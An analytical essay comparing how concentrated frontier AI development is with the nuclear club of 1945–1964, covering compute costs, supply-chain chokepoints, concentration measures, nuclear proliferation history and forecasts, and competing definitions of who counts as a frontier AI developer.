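# How Concentrated Frontier AI Development Is, Compared with the Early Nuclear Club

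## The comparison and the terms it uses

Five states built and tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1964: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Historians and strategists often call them the nuclear club. In late 2026, a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models itself, on computers it owns or rents. Both groups are small, and many researchers think both technologies could harm whole societies. Politicians, scholars and the heads of AI companies have therefore compared the two, often to support proposals to govern AI through institutions like those that states created for nuclear technology.

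The comparison bundles several claims together. As an argument it runs:

1. Only a few actors can train frontier models.
2. High barriers to entry (costs or obstacles that a newcomer must overcome to do what existing members do) keep the number small.
3. In both respects AI resembles nuclear weapons in 1945–1964.
4. So some lessons about rivalry and control carry over from nuclear weapons to AI.

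Belfield (2024) makes a similar argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Belfield argues that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because frontier training depends on huge, visible data centres and on chips that very few firms can make. He adds that AI supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. However, this compares AI with the nuclear world of recent years. Neither the treaty nor the Suppliers Group existed in 1964, so a likeness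 to the early nuclear club needs separate evidence.

The number of actors that can train frontier models depends on which models count as frontier. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) grants that few actors have the necessary computers, but describes AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. It reports that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The claims that few actors have the computers and that development is widespread can both be right, because a notable model need not be a frontier model. The useful figure is the number of developers whose models are within a stated distance of the best model at the time.

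Disagreement is sharper over barriers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, contrasts very high barriers for nuclear weapons with low and declining ones for AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast and says the two technologies are alike in their consequences, not their physics. Yet *The Tragedy of Productivity* also puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is low only compared with the cost of a national weapons programme. This dispute could narrow with evidence on what a frontier training run costs, who can obtain the chips, and how long a follower takes to match a new capability with less money.

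The nuclear club grew from one member to five between 1945 and 1964, so a fair comparison needs the trend in the number of frontier AI developers as well as the number today. Even if AI also has few developers, lessons from the nuclear case carry over only if the small number of nuclear powers helped them avoid war and agree on limits.

### What a bomb needs and what a frontier model needs

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design, fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), the remaining components, and a means of delivering the assembled weapon. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and the major technical barrier is obtaining the fissile material, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001). Most states today could design an early type of atomic bomb, although a reliable weapon requires a technical team with special facilities. Delivery by aircraft,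 ship or truck is relatively easy, but a missile warhead requires considerable further engineering.

Fissile material is physically hard to produce. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of a form that is no use for a weapon, and enrichment means separating out a rarer form with nearly identical properties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes this process as technically difficult and expensive. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive spent fuel. Knowledge of how a bomb works has spread widely since 1945, but a state still cannot build one without fissile material.

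No single substance plays this role in AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute, meaning the computing capacity that trains or runs a model. Skilled people must supply and combine all three. Compute requires specialised chips, data centres to house them, electricity and a great deal of capital. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

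To build a model, developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes these examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numerical settings, called weights or parameters, each time it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected material and reward it for good outputs, such as correct mathematics or working code. Running the finished model to answer requests after release is called inference.

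The balance among these stages has shifted. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that refinements after pre-training typically take much less compute than pre-training itself. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. A newcomer who could afford one large pre-training run would therefore still need to do more to reach the frontier.

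The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would take nearly 19 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $100 million, assuming that each chip runs at 30 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second and costs $5.60 an hour. Ten thousand such chips would need around eleven weeks. Belfield considers a run ten thousand times larger possible by 2030 if the trend holds. It would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100) and five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

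Sastry and colleagues also compare the two production processes. Miners extract uranium ore, and an enrichment plant turns it into fuel or weapons material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model. The match is loose, as they acknowledge, because a chip does the processing rather than undergoing it as uranium does. A chip corresponds better to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

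The products differ more than the processes do. Every additional bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. If a developer publishes the weights of a model, called an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to this. A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the stronger model must already exist. Even a copied model needs chips to run, and serving millions of users takes a great deal of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference, or running trained models, already accounted for most AI compute in 2024.

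### Three meanings of concentration

People who call AI development concentrated may mean that the field has few members, that its members hold very unequal shares of something such as compute or customers, or that a necessary input comes from few suppliers. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only one or a few suppliers can perform.

The number of members or suppliers is a simple headcount. The effective number of members also accounts for unequal shares, and is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four members have a quarter each, the squared shares add up to 0.25, so the effective number is four, the same as the headcount. The effective number falls towards one as a single member comes to dominate.

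An invented case shows how far these measures can diverge. Four developers each own a quarter of the world's AI compute and buy their chips from three competing makers. Five years later there are ten developers. The largest owns 70 per cent of the compute and the other nine split the rest evenly, while two of the three chip makers have gone out of business. The squared shares add up to 0.5 (0.49 for the largest developer and 0.01 for the other nine combined), which gives an effective number of two.

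| Measure | At the start | Five years later | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 4 | 10 | Down |
| Effective number of developers | 4 | 2 | Up |
| Number of chip makers | 3 | 1 | Up |

If two more chip makers had entered the market instead of leaving it, the bottom row would have pointed the other way, even with the rows above it unchanged.

Measured concentration also varies widely between the layers of AI supply. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The use of frontier models, spread over a dozen providers, scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. Advanced packaging, a late step in making AI chips, scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips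 all come from one company, so that layer scores 10,000. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI centres on the least concentrated layer.

That holds for usage, but usage is a poor guide to which developers belong to the club. In such an index, a company with many customers and a model well behind the best counts for far more than a developer with a leading model and few customers. The low score for models is therefore compatible with very few organisations being able to train at the frontier.

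*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records who depends on whom, which none of these measures does. It uses a language model to extract supply, investment, ownership and partnership ties among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. The map misses private deals, and its coverage is densest around the 36 model providers with which the search began. Ties still matter to any count of developers, because two developers count as two members even when they rent from the same cloud company or one investor holds a large stake in both.

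The lesson from the nuclear comparison depends on which meaning of concentration is used. The number of members matters for agreements, which are easier to picture among five parties than among fifty. Denying an input to newcomers depends on the number of suppliers and on whether the states where they operate are willing to stop them selling. Rivalry depends a good deal on shares, since a race between near-equals differs from one with a runner far ahead. Belfield relies on there being both few companies and few suppliers, but one could be true without the other, since a single chip maker might sell to a hundred developers.

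### How scholars have used the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a handbook chapter by Hatz (2025), surveys 43 works from the academic literature on the comparison. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for "artificial intelligence" combined with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up the reference lists. Works qualified if their main aim was to give insight into AI risks or governance and they drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued only for extending existing international agreements or law to particular AI applications, such as weapons systems. These rules suit a summary of lessons, but they also bias the sample, because they could easily have excluded a work whose author studied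 the analogy and decided that nothing followed from it.

The works deal with four kinds of problem: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. They usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies can transform society, have peaceful and harmful uses, came from scientific breakthroughs, and are strategically important. The argument often rests on the scale of the possible harm. Hatz does not list small membership among the similarities. It comes up indirectly, in proposals to control chips as states control fissile material and in the objection that a club of advanced states would deepen the divide between its members and everyone else.

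Several differences recur: AI is software, not a physical substance; it advances much faster; private companies lead its development, where governments once led; outsiders find it much harder to monitor; and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The role of companies affects membership most directly, because every member of the nuclear club was a government, while most frontier developers are firms under a government's jurisdiction. Counting by home country instead of by company reduces the handful of frontier developers to little more than two.

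Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can still be useful despite such differences, because scholars use it for purposes that do not require a close likeness. Some borrow concepts from it. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, rework mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Scholars also draw warnings from past failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to find AI proposals that lock in one country's lead just as unfair. Ord points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, as a reason not to put off safety research in the hope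 that secrecy will buy time. The analogy also makes it easier to raise radical ideas about AI, because governments once discussed an equally radical one, an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

This finding supports a modest reading of the conclusion that lessons carry over, and it does not depend on the premises about numbers. The warning about the Baruch Plan would hold with three frontier developers or with thirty. A more ambitious reading, that control through a few suppliers or a few members would work for AI because it worked for the bomb, does require the two cases to be alike, and Hatz's review does not support it. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* also favors the modest reading, concluding that history offers lessons but no blueprints. The same essay argues that what states were willing to accept shaped the non-proliferation regime, and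 that this was not always the most foolproof instrument. If that is right, the willingness of states needs explaining at least as much as their number does. There is only one nuclear history to explain it from, which Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the authors in the review, call the n=1 problem. That history contains no second club to compare with the first, so there is no way to check what difference the number of members made.

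## How the nuclear club grew from one state to five, 1945–1964

The nuclear club took nineteen years to grow from one member to five. That pace alone is weak evidence of how hard the bomb was to build, because it also depended on which governments wanted one, when they decided to pursue it, and who helped or hindered them.

### The five entries

Fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first drove the wartime Manhattan Project. The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts the project's length at three and a half years. Britain and Canada were partners in it, and many of its scientists had fled from continental Europe. Nobody knew which way of obtaining fissile material would work best, so the project built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. The device it tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 used plutonium, as did the Nagasaki bomb, while the Hiroshima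 bomb used uranium. Germany had surrendered in May, so the project's original motive was gone before the first test.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a plutonium device, in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Its physicists had started work during the war, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent state programme only in August 1945, after the United States had used atomic bombs on Japan. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the American design. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, estimates that this saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

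The Soviet Union also got help from territory the Red Army had occupied. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes German specialists producing uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow, under Nikolaus Riehl, who had done the same work for the Third Reich. In papers the State Department circulated in July 1949, American analysts estimated that more than four-fifths of the Soviet Union's annual uranium supply came from abroad, mostly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

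Britain had helped build the American bomb and expected the partnership to continue in peacetime. Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act, which barred officials from sharing weapons information with any foreign state. The ban even limited joint intelligence work on the Soviet Union. In 1949 British and American analysts still estimated Soviet uranium mining together, but the State Department noted that the Act covered any estimate of how many bombs the ore could yield, so the Americans made that estimate alone.

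A small group of ministers under Clement Attlee decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. They wanted the standing of a great power and doubted that the United States, having just ended one partnership, would always come to Britain's defence. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, brought their knowledge home. Britain tested a plutonium device off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Losing American cooperation made the project slower and more expensive but did not stop it, and probably strengthened the case for an independent weapon. Congress relaxed the law in Britain's favour in 1958, by which time Britain also had a hydrogen bomb.

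France followed on 13 February 1960, when it tested a plutonium device in the Algerian Sahara. Several French scientists had learned how to extract plutonium from spent fuel while working in Montreal on the Canadian part of the wartime project, but the later programme was largely France's own. Pierre Mendès France's government approved secret preparations in December 1954. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard ordered a test for early 1960, and Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power weeks later, kept to that date. French leaders wanted independence from Washington, especially after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt. They also wanted to stay ahead of West Germany, which was rearming. When American analysts wrote their first estimate of which country might come fourth, in June 1957, they did not know that France had already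 made the basic decisions, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005).

China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, place the decision soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan, and American analysts later concluded that Beijing wanted to deter Washington from using nuclear weapons in the Far East. The Soviet Union helped a great deal at first. Its engineers worked on a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, and in October 1957 Moscow promised a sample bomb with technical drawings. The Soviet leadership withdrew that promise in June 1959 and called its specialists home in the summer of 1960. China finished the work alone and tested a device at Lop Nur on 16 October 1964. Of the five nuclear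 states, only China used highly enriched uranium in its first test.

| State | First test | Time since previous entry | From decision to test | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | About 3½ years | Plutonium |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 4 years | Plutonium |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 years 1 month | 5 years 9 months | Plutonium |
| France | February 1960 | 7 years 4 months | About 5 years | Plutonium |
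| China | October 1964 | 4 years 8 months | 9 years 9 months | Highly enriched uranium |

Dating each state's decision to build a bomb involves some judgement. Counting from the first wartime research would lengthen the Soviet programme by about two years. Counting from Gaillard's order would cut the French one to under two years, but would leave out the years France spent building reactors and extracting plutonium. On any reasonable count, later members were no quicker than the first, and Gordin adds that no state since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The states that followed knew that a bomb would work, an advantage Steury calls incalculable, and most had help from spies, allies or returning scientists. But each still had to build its own plants to produce fissile material, usually with a much weaker economy than the American one.

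The gaps between entries depended on when each state decided to build a bomb, as well as on how hard it was to build one. France tested more than seven years after Britain mainly because it decided almost eight years later. China decided within weeks of France but took nearly five years longer to test, plausibly because its industry was weaker and it lost Soviet help. In early 1955 the club had three members, but two more governments had already decided to join.

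### How long the American monopoly would last

Gordin traces three different forecasts of a foreign bomb that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, gave in the autumn of 1945. In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if it made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to twenty years. In November, he told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would need fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty. The twenty-year monopoly that people remember him predicting was the longest of these estimates.

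Groves had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and of the Soviet economy, which the war had wrecked. He also knew that the United States and Britain had gained control of nearly all the world's known uranium, which most other forecasters did not know. Many physicists, who knew their Soviet colleagues better but knew less about the uranium supply, expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. Both estimates pointed to 1951. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

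Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates of how long a Soviet bomb would take, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. He does not conclude that the physicists understood the problem better. The obstacles Groves had identified, such as scarce uranium and ruined heavy industry, slowed the Soviet programme most. His mistake was to assume that a government would work within normal economic limits. Stalin diverted resources from an impoverished population, took industrial equipment from occupied Europe and had prospectors search Central Asia for ore, all without facing unrest at home.

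American intelligence analysts had more time and more evidence than Groves, yet their forecasts got worse. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted it would come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated both dates in July 1949, less than two months before the test. Steury observes that the forecasts became more precise as they became less accurate. According to Burr, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. The agency's director told Congress that the error had been only a few months, but this was true only of the earliest possible date, since the most probable date was almost four years too late.

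The analysts had received a strong hint that they were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The pure metal could be used to separate uranium from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much. The quantity implied that Soviet plants might be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Steury recounts that the analysts discounted this estimate because it was too high for their figures on Soviet ore reserves, which came from prewar geological surveys.

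The analysts also gave too much weight to what they had not found. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water. By July 1949 the analysts had proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, but had not heard even a rumour that Soviet factories were making graphite pure enough for a reactor. The State Department noted that the Soviets could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone, but that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor. A graphite reactor did produce the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

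These errors were harder to see because the question was vague. Forecasters who said "five years" might have meant five years until the Soviets understood the design, ran a reactor, conducted a first test or had a usable stockpile. Gordin shows that people gave the same five-year estimate in 1945, 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the years that had passed. They had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory arguments, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

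### How many states would follow

After Britain tested a nuclear weapon, American officials turned to what they called the fourth-country problem. Their first formal estimate, in June 1957, listed up to ten countries that could make nuclear weapons on a small scale. The analysts were nearly certain that a growing number would have them within a decade, and they gave Japan an even chance. A year later, according to the National Security Archive, they dropped that general prediction and looked more closely at each country's motives.

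The best-known forecast of the period was a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent President Kennedy on 12 February 1963. It covered the diffusion of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), McNamara thought eight new states might acquire the weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. He also estimated how many years each country was from a first test and how strongly it was motivated. The most important estimates appear below with the outcomes.

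| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as estimated in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapon |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Weapons research, no weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built weapons without acknowledging them |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
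| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapon |

The table, as Lavoy reproduces it, does not match his list of eight countries. It omits South Africa, gives no date for Australia, and puts Canada, which is not on the list, closer to a test than any listed country except China. The list is therefore better read as officials' guesses about which countries might choose to build nuclear weapons than as a ranking of which countries were able to.

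Five weeks after the memorandum, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world in which as many as 25 nations had nuclear weapons. He was answering a reporter who had asked whether he still had any hope of a test ban, and he introduced his numbers with the condition "unless we are successful". He was describing what he feared if diplomacy failed, in order to defend his pursuit of it, though later writers often treat his numbers as a failed prediction. His highest figures go well beyond McNamara's list, whose eight new states would have brought the total to twelve.

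The intelligence agencies were less alarmed. In June 1963 they predicted that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years, even though more countries would become able to build them. They were right. China was the only new state to test a bomb in that decade, and Israel built its weapons in secret. The club stayed much smaller than Kennedy had feared and somewhat smaller than McNamara had expected. The agencies' forecast did not depend on the bomb being expensive. According to the National Security Archive, the same estimate put the cost of a basic capacity to make two plutonium bombs a year at between $140 million and $180 million, or a bit under $1 billion in 2005 prices at the upper end. Advanced aircraft or missiles to deliver the bombs would add greatly to the cost.

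### Why capable states abstained

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them if it decided to. McNamara's estimates of the years to a first test are a rough measure of it. Besides China, he thought seven countries could test within six years: Canada, Sweden, Israel, West Germany, India, Italy and Japan. Of these, only Israel and India built a bomb. He thought India could test by 1968, but it did not test until 1974. Lavoy notes that India could have had explosives a few years earlier if its government had ordered a crash programme.

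Of the countries that still had no bomb after China built one, Canada could have built one most easily. It had taken part in the Manhattan Project and had reactors, uranium and trained scientists. But American analysts put it among the unlikely candidates in 1961, and McNamara rated its motivation as very low. The United States was a close ally and would have had strong reasons of its own to defend Canada, so a Canadian bomb would have added little to the country's safety.

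West Germany had a stronger motive, because Soviet forces stood on its border. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and American officials tried to keep it to that promise partly by offering substitutes. They expected that access to the American stockpile in a world war would remove the need for a German bomb. In the early 1960s they also proposed a multilateral force, a nuclear-armed fleet that several NATO allies would run together, but it never sailed. In 1964 American analysts still judged a West German weapon unlikely, and the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* lists their reasons: limited resources, public opinion, the attitudes of German leaders, safeguards and agreements with allies.

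Alliances explain Sweden's case less well than the other two, since Sweden was neutral and had no formal security guarantee. Its armed forces were strongly interested in nuclear weapons, and the country ran a covert weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s. American officials disagreed about how far Sweden would go. In 1958, according to the National Security Archive, the economics counsellor at the embassy in Stockholm thought Washington was exaggerating Swedish potential, while the army attaché broadly accepted Washington's estimate. Public opposition to the bomb grew, the government kept postponing a decision, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

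Alliances were clearly part of the explanation, but not all of it. Britain and France belonged to the same alliance as Canada and West Germany but built bombs anyway, partly because they did not fully trust the American guarantee. Soviet allies were held back more by prohibition than by reassurance. McNamara's table gives no number of years for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, only the remark that the Soviet Union forbade them to build bombs.

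India and Japan are a closer comparison. McNamara thought both had little desire for a bomb but might change their minds if China got one. After China did, India, which had no ally committed to defend it with nuclear weapons, eventually tested a bomb, while Japan, which had an American guarantee, did not. This fits the alliance explanation well, but analysts in 1964 also thought domestic opposition made a Japanese bomb unlikely, and one pair of countries is not enough to separate the two causes.

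Outside pressure had limits too. When China neared its first test, Kennedy's advisers considered military strikes on its nuclear sites, either alone or with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev on joint action, but Khrushchev did not respond to the proposal and argued that a nuclear China would behave with more restraint, as Burr and Montford recount. In September 1964 senior officials under Lyndon Johnson agreed that they would rather let China test than attack without provocation. The club's two strongest members were therefore unwilling to keep China out by force. American analysts had already concluded that agreements and test bans could restrain a national programme but could not stop a government that was set on having one.

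Cost and difficulty did more to hold back poorer states. Israel gave Egypt a strong motive to build a bomb, but McNamara estimated that Egypt was more than ten years from a test. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and then China for nuclear arms, and both refused. Lavoy reports that Egypt gave up the attempt after Israel defeated it in 1967. Analysts could overestimate these barriers too. In 1966 they thought South Africa would need substantial outside help to build a bomb, but it later built six largely on its own before dismantling them.

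Cost and motivation are also harder to separate than McNamara's two columns suggest. An industrial country could cheaply build two crude bombs a year, but a force that could survive a Soviet attack and strike back was expensive. A government might decide that it did not want nuclear weapons because of that expense, and an American analyst would then record low motivation instead of high cost. The ratings also reflected events already under way. By 1963 American officials knew about Israel's secret reactor at Dimona, so they needed little foresight to rate Israel's motivation as fairly high.

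A month after the Chinese test, Rostow (1964), who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* that the decision to build nuclear weapons came from a complex political and military calculation at the top of each government. He concluded that Washington should study what moved that calculation in each capital and act on it directly, instead of relying on general arms control or occasional pressure. The cases support him, since Canada, Sweden and West Germany abstained for different reasons, and a policy that suited one would not have suited the others.

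The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, appointed by President Johnson, warned in early 1965 that other states were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, but most of the states that worried American officials still abstained. Restraint by the two superpowers may have helped a little, though the committee was too pessimistic in treating it as almost necessary for other states to abstain.

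In 1985 American intelligence analysts reviewed why nuclear proliferation had turned out less severe than their predecessors had feared. They concluded that governments in the developing world had never wanted the bomb as much as Washington assumed, and that over the previous decade the costs of building one had risen while the expected gains had fallen. Lavoy links this to the declining appeal of nuclear power and to joint efforts by the superpowers and other suppliers to stop the spread of weapons. He also credits the Johnson administration with slowing proliferation by making its prevention a priority. The timing fits, but his article does not test that claim against the other explanations. The 1985 review centred on developing countries, so it cannot explain why Canada or Sweden did not build the bomb.

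For the comparison with AI, this weakens the idea that high barriers kept the nuclear club small. Barriers explain why Egypt stayed out and why China took almost ten years, but not why Canada, Sweden, West Germany, Italy and Japan stayed out, since any of them could probably have tested a bomb by 1970. The ability to build a bomb also kept spreading while membership hardly grew, because civil nuclear programmes gave more countries the knowledge and reactors to start from. In 1964, the club consisted of the states that were able to build a bomb and had decided it was worth having. About twice as many states were able to build one but had not chosen to.

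Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that had them by 1964, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

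## Who counts as a frontier AI developer

A state joined the nuclear club by testing a bomb. This criterion was clear-cut, and other governments could usually confirm a test, as American officials confirmed the first Soviet one within weeks. Membership also lasted, because a bomb of the 1945 design would still have destroyed a city in 1964, however far American and Soviet weapons had advanced. France and China therefore counted as members in 1964, although neither tested a hydrogen bomb until later in the decade.

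No comparable event marks entry to the AI frontier. The frontier also moves, so a developer can lose its place even though it keeps everything it has made. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an idea of how fast this can happen. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

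The best score has also risen faster since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. At that rate, a developer that matched the best score and then released nothing would be about seven points behind after six months.

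Meta fell further behind the record even as its models improved. Llama 3.1 scored 129 in July 2024, one point below the record. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, when the record was nearly twelve points higher. In August 2026, Meta's best model scored 155, about seven points below the record.

This difference between the two clubs is partly due to how they are defined. A relative definition of the nuclear club, such as states with a hydrogen bomb, would give three members in 1964. An absolute definition of the AI club, such as developers that have beaten GPT-4's original score, would give 14 in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026: eight American, five Chinese and one French. Like the nuclear club, that group can only grow. But few people who worry about frontier AI are thinking of what GPT-4 could do in 2023, so most definitions have to change as the field advances.

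### A fixed training-compute threshold

The simplest test is whether a developer has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, as Epoch AI notes. GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold. By June 2025 there were over 30, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

A fixed compute threshold soon stops separating the leading developers from everyone else. Epoch AI found that only two models exceeded 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 such models in 2023. Based on the figures Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 4,300 H100 chips for three months and costs a little over $50 million. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 400 times the computing capacity of those chips. A higher threshold would help only for a while.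 Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

The test is also hard to apply, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, explains that outsiders have to estimate a model's compute from its hardware and running time, its design and data, or its benchmark scores. Epoch AI searches most thoroughly among companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance. Anthropic, with over a million H100-equivalents, clearly has enough too. That makes eight companies with the hardware to pass the test, and the true number is probably higher, since many other firms could rent a few thousand chips.

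Epoch also has a moving definition, which classes a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. This definition adjusts as models grow, but it can't show whether the field is small, because it would still include only the top five if twenty developers were training models of nearly equal size.

### Distance from the best model

A second test admits developers whose best model scores within a stated distance of the leader. Seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient distance, because it equals about six months of progress at the recent rate. In Epoch AI's data the leader in mid-August 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.5. Six companies had a model within seven points of it:

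| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
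| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 |

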